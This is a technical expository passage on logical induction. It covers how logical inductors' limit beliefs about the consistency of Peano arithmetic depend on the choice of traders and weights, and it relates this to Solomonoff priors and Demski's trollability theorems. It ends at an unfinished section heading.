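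The same holds for any other consistent theory whose axioms a program can list, including theories stronger than the base theory. If ZFC is consistent, an inductor over PA gives a price near 1 on day n to the claim that ZFC has no contradiction of length f(n) or less. Garrabrant and colleagues concede that these results are unimpressive by themselves, since a program that assumes every theory is consistent until it finds a contradiction would do as well. But such a program would take a long time to reject inconsistent theories whose shortest contradictions are very long. By contrast, if a program can quickly write down a sequence of inconsistent theories, the inductor's price on day n for the consistency of the nth theory approaches 0, even when the contradictions are that long.

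Suppose the limit price of Con(PA) is 0.70. For any computable f and large n, the price of "no contradiction within f(n) symbols" is close to 1, so nearly all of the remaining 0.30 must go to "PA is inconsistent, but every contradiction has more than f(n) symbols". The doubt therefore concerns contradictions longer than any length a program could specify in this way, and the inductor still correctly predicts whether a given search will find a contradiction. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this doubt to a human philosopher's speculation about non-standard numbers.

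This is a good defence of the inductor as a forecaster, but it is less help in deciding how far to trust Con(PA) as a new axiom. Assigning Con(PA) a probability of 0.70 or 0.02 is equally compatible with perfect forecasts about finite searches.

### A chain of consistency statements

We can learn more about what the theorems leave open by looking at a series of consistency statements. Let T₀ be PA, and let Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ + Con(Tₙ) for each n. Let cₙ be P∞(Con(Tₙ)), the limit belief that Tₙ is consistent. The theorems of Garrabrant and colleagues imply the following.

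1. *The values never rise.* PA proves that Con(Tₙ₊₁) implies Con(Tₙ), as the first section showed for T₀ and T₁, so by coherence cₙ₊₁ is at most cₙ.
2. *Each value is strictly lower than the one before.* By Gödel's theorem, Tₙ₊₁ does not prove its own consistency. It is therefore consistent with PA that Tₙ is consistent and Tₙ₊₁ is not, and by non-dogmatism this case gets a positive probability, which equals cₙ − cₙ₊₁.
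3. *The values have a positive floor.* If the axioms of PA are true of the ordinary numbers, so are all the sentences Con(T₀), Con(T₁), Con(T₂) and so on, which makes them jointly consistent with PA. A program can list them. By uniform non-dogmatism, some ε above 0 lies below every cₙ.
4. *Each step becomes nearly certain given the one before.* The values fall towards a positive limit c, so the conditional probability of Con(Tₙ₊₁) given Con(Tₙ), which is cₙ₊₁ / cₙ, approaches c / c = 1.

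This excludes some coherent reasoners. One who treated each step as a fresh coin toss would have the values 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which are all strictly between 0 and 1 but have no positive lower bound. However many steps this reasoner had accepted, it would still give the next one probability 1/2. An inductor that has accepted enough consistency statements assigns a high probability to the next one.

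But none of the four steps determines c₀, the probability of Con(PA) itself. The table gives illustrative values for the three coherent reasoners from the first section.

| Reasoner | c₀ | c₁ | c₂ | c₃ | Limit c | Con(T₁) given Con(T₀) | Con(T₃) given Con(T₂) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.976 | 0.974 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.998 |
| Suspicious | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.008 | 0.007 | 0.005 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
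| Trusts PA, doubts the extension | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.008 | 0.007 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.88 |

All three rows satisfy the constraints above. The suspicious reasoner thinks PA is almost certainly inconsistent, yet its conditional probabilities also rise towards 1. Because its values fall only from 0.02 to 0.005, at most 13 steps can each reduce its remaining confidence by a tenth or more. The third reasoner loses almost all its confidence in the first step, and the constraints would allow an equally steep fall at the thousandth step instead.

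The Occam bounds also imply that no program can compute, for each k, a number N(k) such that from step N(k) on, every conditional probability in the chain is above 1 − 2⁻ᵏ. Suppose one could, and consider the sentence "T with index N(k) is consistent, but the next theory is not". A computer can print this sentence from a description of k, which takes about 2 log₂ k bits, and a fixed amount of extra text. By the Occam bounds, its probability is therefore at least some positive constant divided by k². But its probability would also have to be below 2⁻ᵏ, which is impossible for large k. So the inductor's doubt along the chain dies out more slowly than any computable rate.

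Uniform non-dogmatism also does not favor true theories. It applies to any consistent theory whose axioms a program can list, so PA + "PA is inconsistent" has a positive probability too, and its floor could be higher than the chain's.

### What Garrabrant and colleagues asked for

Before defining the criterion, Garrabrant and colleagues list 17 desiderata for reasoning about logical facts, collected from earlier literature. They judge their inductor against these desiderata as follows.

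- *Met.* The method is computable and its limit is coherent. Its daily prices are approximately coherent, follow statistical patterns and are well calibrated. It satisfies non-dogmatism and uniform non-dogmatism, and it dominates the universal semimeasure. It has workable conditional probabilities, knows its own current beliefs, and trusts its future ones. No efficient strategy can exploit it.
- *Not met.* It lacks Gaifman inductivity. It is far too slow for practical use, and one cannot direct its effort to the sentences that matter for a decision.
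- *Unclear.* It may or may not give sensible answers about impossible cases, such as what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false. It is also uncertain how far it can credit a new theory for explaining old evidence, as physicists credited general relativity for explaining Mercury's orbit.

They designed the inductor only to be computable and to resist exploitation, and the other ten requirements on the first list follow from these two. They take this as evidence that the criterion captures part of what good reasoning about logic involves, though they accept that readers may disagree about properties that hold only in the long run.

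They also state that no method can meet all 17 desiderata, because computability, a coherent limit and Gaifman inductivity can't hold together. They cite Sawin and Demski's 2013 theorem for a related conflict that needs only a very weak form of coherence but adds non-dogmatism. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter account of the same work, lists only the 12 desiderata that the inductor meets, so it leaves Gaifman inductivity off the list.

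Of the 12 desiderata, the demand that probabilities follow statistical patterns seems the most likely to help with Con(PA), since axiom systems in long use have a good record. But the theorem behind it covers only sequences of sentences that the base theory decides. For example, if nobody can efficiently predict certain very late digits of π, the inductor gives a probability of about 10 per cent to each claim that one of these digits is a 7, and the deductive process eventually settles every such claim. The theorems on unbiased prices have the same restriction, because they compare prices with what the base theory proves, and it proves neither an independent sentence nor its negation. The theorems that do cover independent sentences are about how their prices relate, for example that the prices of a sentence and its negation add up to 1.

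Garrabrant and colleagues end with four open questions. They ask how to direct an inductor's effort to a chosen problem such as Goldbach's conjecture, how to make its answers about impossible cases reliable, how to account for scientists inventing theories that explain old evidence, and whether efficient programs based on the same idea would work well in practice. They do not ask which coherent limit an inductor should approach.

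## Whether the traders amount to an arbitrary prior

Non-dogmatism keeps a logical inductor's limit price for Con(PA) strictly between 0 and 1 but doesn't determine its value. In the algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues, that value depends on the designer's choice of a list of traders, a weight for each trader, and a procedure for setting prices. By changing a single weight, the designer can make the price converge to any fraction strictly between 0 and 1, and the result is still a logical inductor.

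### How the algorithm sets prices

The algorithm combines the orders of all efficient traders into the order of one large trader, the trading firm. Each day the algorithm then searches for prices at which the firm can gain almost nothing.

The algorithm lists traders as pairs of a program and a polynomial, because no program can tell in general whether another program runs in polynomial time. On day n it runs the program for as many steps as the polynomial allows, and if the program hasn't produced a valid trading strategy by then, that trader does nothing for the day. Every efficient trader appears at least once on this list. Trader k doesn't trade until day k, so the firm includes at most n traders on day n.

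The firm holds a copy of each trader for every budget of b = 1, 2, 3, … dollars. A copy places the same orders as the original until an order could take its losses beyond b dollars in some surviving world. The firm then shrinks the order to fit the budget, and once the original's possible losses have reached b dollars, the copy stops trading for good. A trader that exploits the market never risks more than some fixed amount, so the firm never shrinks the orders of its copies with larger budgets.

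Finally, the firm multiplies the orders of trader k's copy with budget b by the weight 2^(−k−b) and adds up the results. The first trader's one-dollar copy has weight 1/4, its two-dollar copy 1/8, and so on. Together, the copies can lose at most the sum of each copy's budget times its weight. This sum is the product of a sum over traders, 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, and a sum over budgets, 1/2 + 2/4 + 3/8 + … = 2, so the firm never loses more than 2 dollars in any surviving world.

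The price-setting procedure, which Garrabrant and colleagues call the market maker, can work out the firm's order for day n at any list of prices before it publishes one. Suppose it adjusts a list by raising the price of each sentence by the number of shares the firm would buy, or lowering it by the number the firm would sell, while keeping every price between $0 and $1. The firm's order varies continuously with the prices, so this adjustment is a continuous map from a finite-dimensional cube to itself. By Brouwer's fixed point theorem, it leaves some list of prices unchanged. At those prices, the firm buys only sentences priced at $1 and sells only sentences priced at $0, so it can't make a profit in any world.

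The fixed-point prices may be irrational, so the market maker searches through the finite lists of rational prices and publishes the first one at which the firm gains at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n in every world. Over all days, the firm gains at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 dollar.

If an efficient trader exploited these prices, one of its copies would too. The firm's gain is at least that copy's gain times its weight, minus the 2 dollars the other copies may lose, so the firm's gain would have no limit. But the firm always gains less than a dollar, so no efficient trader exploits the prices.

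### What the designer chooses

The proof works for many versions of the algorithm. A designer can vary the following.

- *The order of the traders.* It depends on the programming language and on how the algorithm codes programs, polynomials and sentences. Any trader can come first.
- *The weights.* Other positive numbers work as well as 2^(−k−b), provided that the sum of budget times weight is finite and a program can still calculate the firm's order.
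- *The search for prices.* Several lists of prices may pass the market maker's test. For example, if no trader wants to buy or sell φ at any price between 30 and 60 cents, the whole range may pass, and the order of the search decides. The algorithm gives price 0 to sentences that no trader has mentioned yet, but other defaults are possible.
- *The time limit on traders.* It could be exponential instead of polynomial.

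The time limit on traders has no effect on which limit beliefs are possible. *Logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes*, a forum post, calls the choice of polynomial time "rather arbitrary" and states a theorem that if we look at an ordinary logical inductor's prices only on days 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on (day 2^(2ⁿ) for each n), traders that run in exponential time can't exploit them. This holds because a number of steps that is exponential in n is polynomial in 2^(2ⁿ). The selected prices converge to the same limits as the full sequence, so the stricter test excludes no set of limit beliefs.

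The order of the traders can matter a great deal. For example, suppose an optimist and a pessimist trade an independent sentence φ, whose price on a given day is p. The optimist buys 0.80 − p shares of φ, so it sells if the price is above 0.80. The pessimist buys 0.20 − p shares. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose also that nobody else trades φ, both traders start on day 1, and the market maker finds the exact price at which their orders cancel.

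If the optimist is first on the list and the pessimist second, their copies have total weights of 1/2 and 1/4. Their orders cancel out at a price of 0.60, where the optimist buys 0.2 shares and the pessimist sells 0.4. Each day's trade means the optimist could lose another 12 cents if φ is false, and the pessimist another 16 cents if φ is true. The pessimist's copies therefore reach their budgets sooner, and its influence on the firm's order shrinks faster. This pushes up the price, so the optimist buys less and risks less. In the long run the price approaches 0.80.

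If we swap the two traders on the list, the price starts at 0.40 and approaches 0.20 for the same reason. Each trader's opinions are the same in both cases, and PA never shows either trader to be wrong.

If PA proved φ on day 10, the optimist's shares would be worth a dollar each in every surviving world. The optimist's copies that were still trading would have more to spend, and the pessimist's copies would have lost money. The algorithm rewards good forecasts about theorems in this way. An independent sentence brings no such payout, and the budgets only limit how long each side can keep trading.

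### An inductor that gives PA's inconsistency 90 per cent

Limit beliefs on independent sentences therefore depend on details of the algorithm, at least in a simplified case. We can also prove that the criterion itself allows any value. Let φ be any independent sentence, r a fraction strictly between 0 and 1, and δ a small margin. We add a trader called the anchor to the firm, with weight 1 and no budget limit. When the price of φ is below r − δ, the anchor buys a number of shares equal to the difference. When the price is above r + δ, it sells a number of shares equal to the difference. In between, it does nothing. Its order varies continuously with the price, as the rules for traders require.

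1. *The anchor gains at most 3 dollars.* The market maker keeps the total gain of the enlarged firm below 1 dollar, and the other traders lose at most 2. So in every surviving world, the anchor's net worth is always below 3 dollars.
2. *Its average net worth grows with every trade.* The anchor's net worth depends only on whether φ is true. Since φ is independent, worlds of both kinds survive every day. Consider the weighted average of the two net worths, with weight r on the worlds where φ is true and 1 − r on the others. By this average, a share of φ is worth r dollars. The anchor buys only when the price is more than δ below r and sells only when it is more than δ above r, so each share it trades adds more than δ to the average.
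3. *It trades a limited number of shares.* The average can't exceed 3 dollars, because neither net worth does. The anchor therefore trades at most 3/δ shares over all days.
4. *Its losses are limited.* It can lose at most a dollar on each share, so it never loses more than 3/δ dollars.
5. *The market is still a logical inductor.* If an efficient trader exploited the market, one of its copies would gain without limit. The others could lose only 2 dollars and the anchor 3/δ, so the firm would gain without limit too, but the market maker prevents this.
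6. *The limit price lies within δ of r.* The prices of a logical inductor converge. If the price of φ converged to a value above r + δ, the anchor would eventually sell at least some fixed number of shares every day, and the total would exceed 3/δ. The same argument rules out a limit below r − δ.

Now let φ be "PA is inconsistent", with r = 0.90 and δ = 0.01. The anchor trades at most 300 shares in total. If the price on some day is 0.30, the anchor buys 0.59 shares. Each share is worth 0.90 by the weighted average, so the average rises by 0.59 × 0.60, or about 35 cents. The average never falls and can't rise above 3 dollars, so the price can be 0.30 or lower on at most eight days. The limit price of "PA is inconsistent" is between 0.89 and 0.91, and by coherence the limit for Con(PA) is between 0.09 and 0.11.

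This reasoner satisfies every theorem about logical inductors, including the one on bounded consistency, so it learns to forecast that searches for a contradiction in PA will fail. Yet it assigns a probability of about 0.9 to PA being inconsistent. Setting r = 0.01 instead produces a logical inductor that assigns Con(PA) a probability of about 0.99. The Occam bounds hold for both, because their constant C may differ between inductors.

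A sharper estimate of the losses makes the margin δ unnecessary. The weighted average never falls below 0, and the anchor's net worth where φ is true stays below 3 dollars. So where φ is false, the anchor loses at most 3r/(1 − r) dollars, which is 27 dollars for r = 0.90. Where φ is true, it similarly loses at most 3(1 − r)/r dollars, or about 33 cents. Neither limit depends on δ, so we can set δ to 0 and let the anchor buy r − p shares at any price p. Each day then adds (r − p)² to the average. These squares add up to at most 3 over all days, so the price must converge to exactly r. The limits also show why r must stay strictly between 0 and 1. Where φ is false, the limit is 2,997 dollars for r = 0.999 and grows without bound as r approaches 1, as we would expect from non-dogmatism.

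The anchor is also on the list already, because it needs almost no time to work out its order and so counts as an efficient trader, though it is perhaps far down the list, with a tiny weight. With r = 0.90 it never loses more than 27 dollars, so a copy with a budget of 28 dollars always trades in full. A designer only has to raise the weight of this one copy by 1 to make the price of "PA is inconsistent" converge to 0.90. To this extent the weights do act as a prior, since they represent an opinion about Con(PA) that proving theorems in PA will not correct.

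The designer doesn't need to know that φ is independent, because the anchor determines the price only if PA neither proves nor refutes φ. Suppose PA proves φ while the anchor keeps selling it. Another trader on the list waits for the proof and then buys 4ⁿ shares of φ on each day n. It can't lose money, because φ is true in every surviving world. To keep the firm's gain below 1 dollar, the market maker has to move the price towards 1 so quickly that the anchor's total losses are finite. Step 5 then applies as before, and the price of φ converges to 1.

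### Several sentences at once

We can extend the method to any finite list of sentences. Take Con(PA) and Con(PA + Con(PA)), which the first section called B and A. PA allows them to be both true, both false, or B true and A false. We write each of these three combinations as a sentence and give each sentence a positive fraction, with the fractions adding up to 1. Once the deductive process has printed the theorems that exclude the fourth combination, the anchor buys each sentence when its price is below its fraction and sells it when its price is above, in proportion to the difference.

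The proof is nearly the same. We weight the worlds where each combination holds by that combination's fraction. Each day then adds the sum of the three squared differences between fraction and price to the anchor's average net worth. This average stays below 3 dollars, so all three prices converge to their fractions. If a combination has fraction a, the anchor's loss in the worlds where it holds is at most 3(1 − a)/a dollars, or 297 dollars for a = 0.01.

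The inductor can therefore match any of the three coherent reasoners from the first section. Fractions of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give it the trusting reasoner's opinions about A and B. Fractions of 0.01, 0.98 and 0.01 make it trust PA and doubt the extension, and fractions of 0.01, 0.01 and 0.98 give it the suspicious reasoner's opinions. A designer can also fix the first thousand values in the chain of consistency statements from the previous section, as long as each is lower than the one before. The theorems about the chain restrict only the later values.

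It follows that for any coherent distribution over PA, any finite list of sentences and any margin of error, some logical inductor has limit beliefs within that margin of the distribution on every sentence in the list. In this sense, the limits of logical inductors are dense among the coherent distributions. If the distribution gives some possible combination a probability of 0, the designer can use a tiny positive fraction for it. The result holds even for the distribution that gives every truth of arithmetic probability 1, so some logical inductor has limit beliefs within 0.01 of the right answer on each of the first million sentences. However, nobody could choose the right fractions without knowing which of those sentences are true.

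The agreement can't extend to all sentences at once, because every logical inductor gives total weight 0 to the completion that consists of exactly the truths of arithmetic. Suppose an inductor gave it positive weight. Conditioning its limit beliefs on finitely many true sentences would then exclude enough of the other completions to leave the true one with more than half of the remaining weight. A sentence would then be true exactly when its conditional probability was above 1/2. The limit beliefs are arithmetically definable, so a formula of arithmetic would define truth, contrary to Tarski's theorem. A designer can raise the probabilities of any finite number of true Π1 sentences to 0.99, but by the argument in the section on the 2013 theorem, others will have probabilities arbitrarily close to 0.

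### Averages of inductors

Averaging two inductors' prices can produce a given limiting probability for Con(PA), but the averaged daily prices may not be acceptable. For example, if one inductor's price converges to 0.10 and another's to 0.90, their average converges to 0.50. That limit is acceptable because averages of coherent distributions are coherent.

*The set of Logical Inductors is not Convex*, another forum post, answers a question by Sam Eisenstat with a counterexample. For any logical inductor, let λ(n) be the previous section's self-referential sentence, which is true exactly when the inductor prices it below 50 cents on day n. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of λ(n) on day n approaches 50 cents as n grows. It ends up so close that no efficient trader can tell whether it is just above or just below 50 cents.

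Suppose we build a second inductor by the same algorithm, but give its traders enough time to run the first inductor's program. These traders can work out whether λ(n) is true before they place an order on day n. To avoid being exploited by them, the second inductor's price must approach $1 for the true sentences and $0 for the false ones. The average of the two inductors' prices therefore approaches 75 cents for a true λ(n) and 25 cents for a false one. A trader with little computing time can tell from the average price whether λ(n) is true. It buys a share at about 75 cents or sells one at about 25, waits until the deductive process settles the sentence, then repeats this with a new sentence. It makes about 25 cents each time, so the average isn't a logical inductor.

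PA decides every sentence in this counterexample. The counterexample shows that one can't safely average daily prices, but it doesn't rule out that an average of two sets of limit beliefs is the limit of some other inductor. The post's comments add a counting argument about limits. Every logical inductor is a program, so there are only countably many inductors and countably many sets of limit beliefs. Two different limits have uncountably many averages, one for each real weight between 0 and 1, so most of these averages are not limits of any inductor. The comments leave open whether averages with rational weights are.

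This makes little practical difference for Con(PA) alone. Only countably many real numbers can be its limit price, but the anchor shows that these include every fraction strictly between 0 and 1. The average of two coherent distributions is also coherent, so for any finite list of sentences, some inductor comes as close to that average as we like.

Another comment under the same post describes a setting with a restricted class of betting strategies and calls the weighting over them a "prior". Even with fixed weights, more than one forecaster can do well against all these strategies, and such forecasters form a convex set, so any average of two of them also belongs to it. The weighting therefore acts partly as a prior, but it does not always determine a single set of probabilities. When the weights allow several, the order of the market maker's search determines which one the 2016 algorithm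 uses.

### Making the prior explicit

*Universal Inductors*, a post that followed the 2016 paper, presents logical induction in a form closer to an ordinary prior. A universal inductor is a sequence of probability distributions over infinite bit strings, one for each day. A program can calculate the probability that a string starts with any given finite sequence of bits. When the distributions are used to price statements such as "bit 7 is a 1", the prices must form a logical inductor for a deductive process that never prints anything.

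To reason about PA, we match the bits with the sentences of arithmetic, so that bit 7 is a 1 if the seventh sentence is true. On each day we condition on the theorems that PA's deductive process has printed so far, which gives a logical inductor over PA. The probability of Con(PA) is the probability that a particular bit is a 1, given the bits that PA's theorems fix. If we condition the same universal inductor on the theorems of ZFC instead, we get a logical inductor over ZFC. Before conditioning, the distribution contains no information about arithmetic apart from what its traders happen to bet on.

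The designer also has to choose starting probabilities for bits that no trader has mentioned. One construction treats them as independent fair coins, so every sentence has probability 1/2 until a trader first mentions it. The 2016 algorithm would start the same sentence at 0. Later trading may move the price in either case, but no theorem determines what the price of an independent sentence should be.

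*Universal Inductors* leaves open whether, for any two universal inductors with limits P and Q, there is a positive constant ε such that Q gives every finite string more than ε times the probability that P gives it. Even if there is, no single ε works for all pairs, because the anchor can make a sentence's probability 0.5 in one limit and arbitrarily small in another. For a given pair, such constants in both directions would bound the factor by which the two priors' probabilities for any string could differ. The usual defence of Solomonoff's method of prediction relies on this kind of guarantee.

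### Why data don't correct the choice

Solomonoff's method also depends on an arbitrary choice of universal computer, which is in effect a choice of programming language. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth 2022) gives the example of a string that begins with ten 0s. In an ordinary programming language, the program for endless 0s is shorter than the program for ten 0s followed by endless 1s. In a contrived language, the second program is shorter, and a reasoner who uses that language expects the next bit to be a 1.

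Defenders of the method reply that the difference fades with more data. For any two universal computers, the first computer's prior gives every string at least a fixed positive multiple of the probability that the second's gives it. A theorem of David Blackwell and Lester Dubins, much like Gaifman and Snir's on two reasoners, then implies that the two priors come to agree with probability 1 as both receive the same data.

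Suppose a prior makes "every bit is 0" 2¹⁰⁰ times less likely than "the bits are fair coin tosses". Each 0 that arrives has probability 1 on the first hypothesis and 1/2 on the second, so it doubles the odds in favour of the first. After a hundred 0s the two hypotheses are equally likely, and after 110 the first is about a thousand times likelier than the second.

For Con(PA), the data would be checks that PA has no proof of a contradiction within some number of symbols. PA proves the result of each check, so the result has probability 1 on either hypothesis and doesn't change the odds. A reasoner who starts with odds of nine to one against Con(PA) will still have them after any number of checks.

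Neth argues that the apparent advantage of Solomonoff's method in this comparison disappears once we ask for a method that someone could use. The Solomonoff priors are uncomputable, and the usual reply is that computable approximations exist. But by Putnam's diagonal argument, which Gaifman and Snir also used, every computable prior gives probability 0 to some computable sequence. The sequence depends on the prior, so one approximation may give probability 0 to a sequence that has positive probability under another. Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart proved that if one prior gives positive probability to something that a second prior rules out, the first also gives positive probability to polarisation, in which the same data drive the two towards complete disagreement.

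Defenders therefore must choose between a prior that converges with its rivals but is uncomputable, and a computable prior whose disagreements with its rivals may last forever. One could require all acceptable approximations to rule out the same sequences. Neth objects that this would build in assumptions about the world that go beyond computability, and that the method was meant to avoid such assumptions.

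Logical inductors avoid part of this dilemma. Their daily prices are computable, and their limit beliefs still give positive probability to every computable sequence of the b symbols, as the previous section showed. All inductors converge to the same answers on sentences that PA decides, whatever their traders and weights, because their prices must converge to 1 on sentences PA proves and 0 on sentences it disproves. If the constants that *Universal Inductors* asks about exist, the theorem of Blackwell and Dubins implies that the limits of any two inductors converge given data about the b symbols. Without those constants, this convergence would need another proof.

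On independent sentences, inductors do worse than Neth's approximations. Neth's approximations may disagree because they are computable, so their disagreement seems to result from limited computing power. But two inductors that give Con(PA) probabilities of 0.10 and 0.99 disagree even in the limit of unlimited computation, after both have received every theorem of PA.

A defender of logical induction can answer that every inductive method needs a starting point. Neth similarly says that his argument does not count against subjective Bayesians, who hold that a prior expresses a person's own assumptions and never expected all reasonable people to converge. By the same standard, having a probability for Con(PA) that depends on where it starts is not a fault peculiar to logical induction. Nobody has offered a method that gives Con(PA) a probability without a starting point, and the priors of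 Hutter and colleagues and of Demski also depended on the order of a list or on notation.

This answer is sound as far as it goes, but the starting point is unusual. A Bayesian statistician who writes down a prior can look at the number it gives to a hypothesis and change it if it seems absurd. Someone who lists programs in order of length and gives them weights 2^(−k−b) has not considered Con(PA), and the 2016 paper offers no way to find out which value its price will approach. The limit could be 0.99 or 0.02. Subjective Bayesians defend a prior as an expression of what someone believes, but it is hard to see whose belief about arithmetic the order of a list of programs expresses.

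The anchor removes this difficulty for any particular sentence, since the designer can write the intended probability into the algorithm and defend or revise it like any other opinion. But the anchor covers only finitely many sentences, and PA leaves infinitely many undecided. The order of the list of traders, the weights and the market maker's search still influence the probabilities of the rest.

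## Updating a fixed prior on proved theorems, 2016 to 2018

A designer who wants to defend a probability for Con(PA) could drop the traders, write down one computable prior, and apply Bayes' rule each time the theorem prover finds a theorem. Critics could then inspect the prior directly, and every later change of belief would follow from it by Bayes' rule. In most earlier methods, a proof changes beliefs differently. Demski's 2012 program, for example, deletes a sentence when its search finds a contradiction.

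No computable prior can be coherent over PA, so the fixed prior has to give some theorems a probability below 1 until they are proved. It can still be propositionally coherent, respecting the rules for "and", "or", "not" and "if", because a program can check those with truth tables. Demski showed in 2016, in *All Mathematicians are Trollable*, that the belief in an independent sentence need not settle as the prior is conditioned on more and more theorems, so the sensible limit that researchers hoped for may not exist.

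### An order of theorems that lowers a belief

Suppose a reasoner gives Con(PA) a probability of 0.60. It gives each of certain very late digits of π a probability of 0.5 of being odd, and treats the digits as independent of each other and of Con(PA). PA can prove whether each digit is odd or even, but the reasoner has not yet seen the proofs.

Someone computes the first digit, finds it is odd, and shows the reasoner a proof of "if PA is consistent, then this digit is odd". The theorem is trivial, because the digit is odd whether or not PA is consistent. But it rules out "PA is consistent and the digit is even", to which the reasoner had given a weight of 0.30. That leaves 0.30 for consistency and 0.40 for inconsistency, so the belief in Con(PA) falls from 0.60 to 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43. Repeating this with a second digit lowers it to 0.27, and a third digit lowers it to 0.16. After ten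 digits it is about 0.0015.

Theorems of the form "if PA is inconsistent, then this digit is odd" have the opposite effect. Twenty of them, each about a new digit, raise the belief that PA is consistent from 0.0015 to above 0.999. The informant can then start lowering it again, still reporting only true statements.

If the informant then proved that each of these digits is odd, the belief would return to 0.60. Under Bayes' rule, the order of a finite set of theorems does not affect the final belief. But there are always more digits, and the informant can keep showing implications about new ones before the reasoner learns the digits themselves.

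Demski calls such an informant a troll and such a reasoner trollable. People can also lose confidence in an assumption when they learn its consequences. Demski notes that they may come to doubt the axiom of choice after learning the Banach–Tarski theorem, which uses the axiom to show that one can cut a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size.

### Why every computable prior has this weakness

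A better prior might be more accurate about π, but it would be inaccurate about something else. For any sentence a with positive probability, PA has a theorem t to which the reasoner assigns probability at most 1/2 given a. The proof is by contradiction.

1. Suppose that, given a, every theorem has a probability above 1/2. The negation of a refutable sentence is a theorem, so every refutable sentence has a probability below 1/2.
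2. A program could then compute any sentence's probability given a, and answer "yes" if it is above 1/2 and "no" otherwise. It would answer "yes" to all theorems and "no" to all refutable sentences, and it would always answer.
3. No such program exists. Gödel's technique gives a sentence s that PA proves equivalent to "the program answers 'no' to s". If the program answers "no", a finite calculation confirms this, so PA proves s and the answer should have been "yes". If it answers "yes", PA refutes s and the answer should have been "no".

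(This assumes that the prior's probabilities are exact fractions. If the program can only approximate them, 1/2 becomes 0.51.)

Since t is a theorem, "if a, then t" is also a theorem. Conditioning on it leaves the weight of "not a" unchanged and keeps at most half the weight of a, so the odds of a fall by at least half. To raise the probability of a, the troll applies the lemma to "not a". If the prior gives positive probability to every sentence consistent with PA, the probability of an independent sentence never reaches 0 or 1, and the conditioned prior is still computable and propositionally coherent. The lemma therefore applies again after every update, and the troll can continue forever. Demski credits this argument mainly to Garrabrant.

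A reader asked whether the belief in a would stay within limits if the theorem prover always followed "if a, then t" with "if not a, then t". The two theorems are together equivalent to t, so the pair undoes the trick in the example with π, where the digits were independent of Con(PA). But in general, learning t can change the belief in a, and the lemma does not limit the total change over many such pairs.

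The same method works on sentences that PA will eventually prove or refute, so a reasoner can be confidently wrong about a theorem until it sees the proof. A logical inductor's prices converge whatever order the theorems come in. Demski worries less about hostile informants than about the reasoner's own theorem prover, which might happen to produce theorems in a misleading order.

### Conditioning on provability

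Demski's main theorem concerns a reasoner that conditions on "PA proves t" instead of on t. *Naturalistic Logical Updates*, an earlier post, had proposed this so that a reasoner would respond to new proofs in a way its earlier self would endorse. If another computer runs the same proof search, the reasoner should also treat that computer's results like its own.

The reasoner follows a logic of provability called GLS, which includes every sentence of the form "if PA proves φ, then φ". PA cannot prove all of these. A program can decide what follows in GLS, so a computable prior can be coherent with respect to it. When φ is a contradiction, the sentence is equivalent to Con(PA), so this prior gives Con(PA) probability 1 from the start, provided that Con(PA) uses the prior's own formula for "PA proves". The prior treats quantified sentences as opaque units, so it might not give probability 1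 to a reworded version of Con(PA).

This protects Con(PA), but not other sentences. Call a sentence possible if PA does not refute it.

1. Given that a is possible, there is a theorem t for which "PA proves 'if a, then t'" has a probability of at most 1/2. The earlier proof carries over, because if PA proved both "if a, then t" and "if a, then not t", it would refute a.
2. If PA refutes a, then it proves "if a, then t" automatically. Conditioning on "PA proves 'if a, then t'" therefore keeps all the weight on "a is not possible" and at most half the weight on "a is possible".
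3. The reasoner is certain that whatever PA proves is true, so it gives a no more probability than "a is possible". Repeating step 2 pushes both towards 0.

The lemma in *All Mathematicians are Trollable* is slightly different, and its proof reverses an inequality. According to the lemma, some theorem t has probability at most 1/2 of being possible, given that a is possible. A reasoner that thinks PA decides almost nothing is a counterexample, since it considers nearly every sentence possible. Demski's theorem holds if step 1 replaces the lemma.

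Demski also proves that some sentences stay open forever, meaning the reasoner never rules out a proof or a refutation. A troll can add its own theorems to any stream of theorems. After the nth round, it halves the odds of each of the first n open sentences n times, then doubles them n times. Some beliefs then repeatedly come arbitrarily close to both 0 and 1.

### Why predicting the troll does not help

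Someone at MIRI suggested that the reasoner goes wrong by ignoring where its information comes from. If a person chooses which balls from a pit to show you, and you know how they choose, you learn little about the pit from the colours you see. A reasoner that expected the troll's next theorem would likewise learn little from it.

In a follow-up of May 2016, Demski argued that this can't work. A simple troll can go through the theorems of PA in order, t₁, t₂, t₃ and so on, and show the reasoner "if a, then tₙ" for each one. These implications all hold automatically if a is false, so each one multiplies the odds of a by the probability the reasoner gave the new theorem, assuming a and the earlier theorems.

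A reasoner that learns the pattern will give increasing probabilities, perhaps 1/2, then 2/3, then 3/4, but the product of the first n of these is 1/(n + 1), which still goes to 0. The belief in a would survive only if the probabilities approached 1 so quickly that their product stayed above some positive number. From some point on, all the remaining theorems together would then have a probability above 1/2, given a and the theorems already shown. But by the lemma, at least one of them has a probability of 1/2 or less, so the product goes to 0 and so does the belief in a.

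This troll does not need to know the prior, and it may have much less computing power than the reasoner. A reasoner that had already proved each tₙ itself would be safe, but this helps little if the misleading order comes from its own theorem prover. Demski's remaining options were an uncomputable prior, a reasoner that never becomes certain of even simple patterns, and incoherence.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) attributes the oscillations to the prior containing no correct hypothesis. Bayes' rule moves weight away from hypotheses that a proved theorem contradicts and onto the remaining ones. By the argument about the simple troll, a computable prior gives total weight 0 to the completions of PA, so every hypothesis with positive weight eventually contradicts some theorem.

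Demski also came to doubt that a reasoner must use Bayes' rule to update on proofs. *Questioning GLS-Coherence*, from June 2016, separates two requirements that the earlier proposal had conflated. The first is that I trust my later self, so that if I learned I would later give φ a probability of p, I would adopt p now. The second is that my beliefs after seeing a proof equal my earlier probabilities conditional on that proof. The first implies the second only if I can predict exactly how I will react to the proof, and a reasoner with limited computing power often can't. Logical inductors trust their future prices in roughly the first sense without updating by Bayes' rule, which weakens the case for requiring Bayesian updates.

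### Eisenstat's prior

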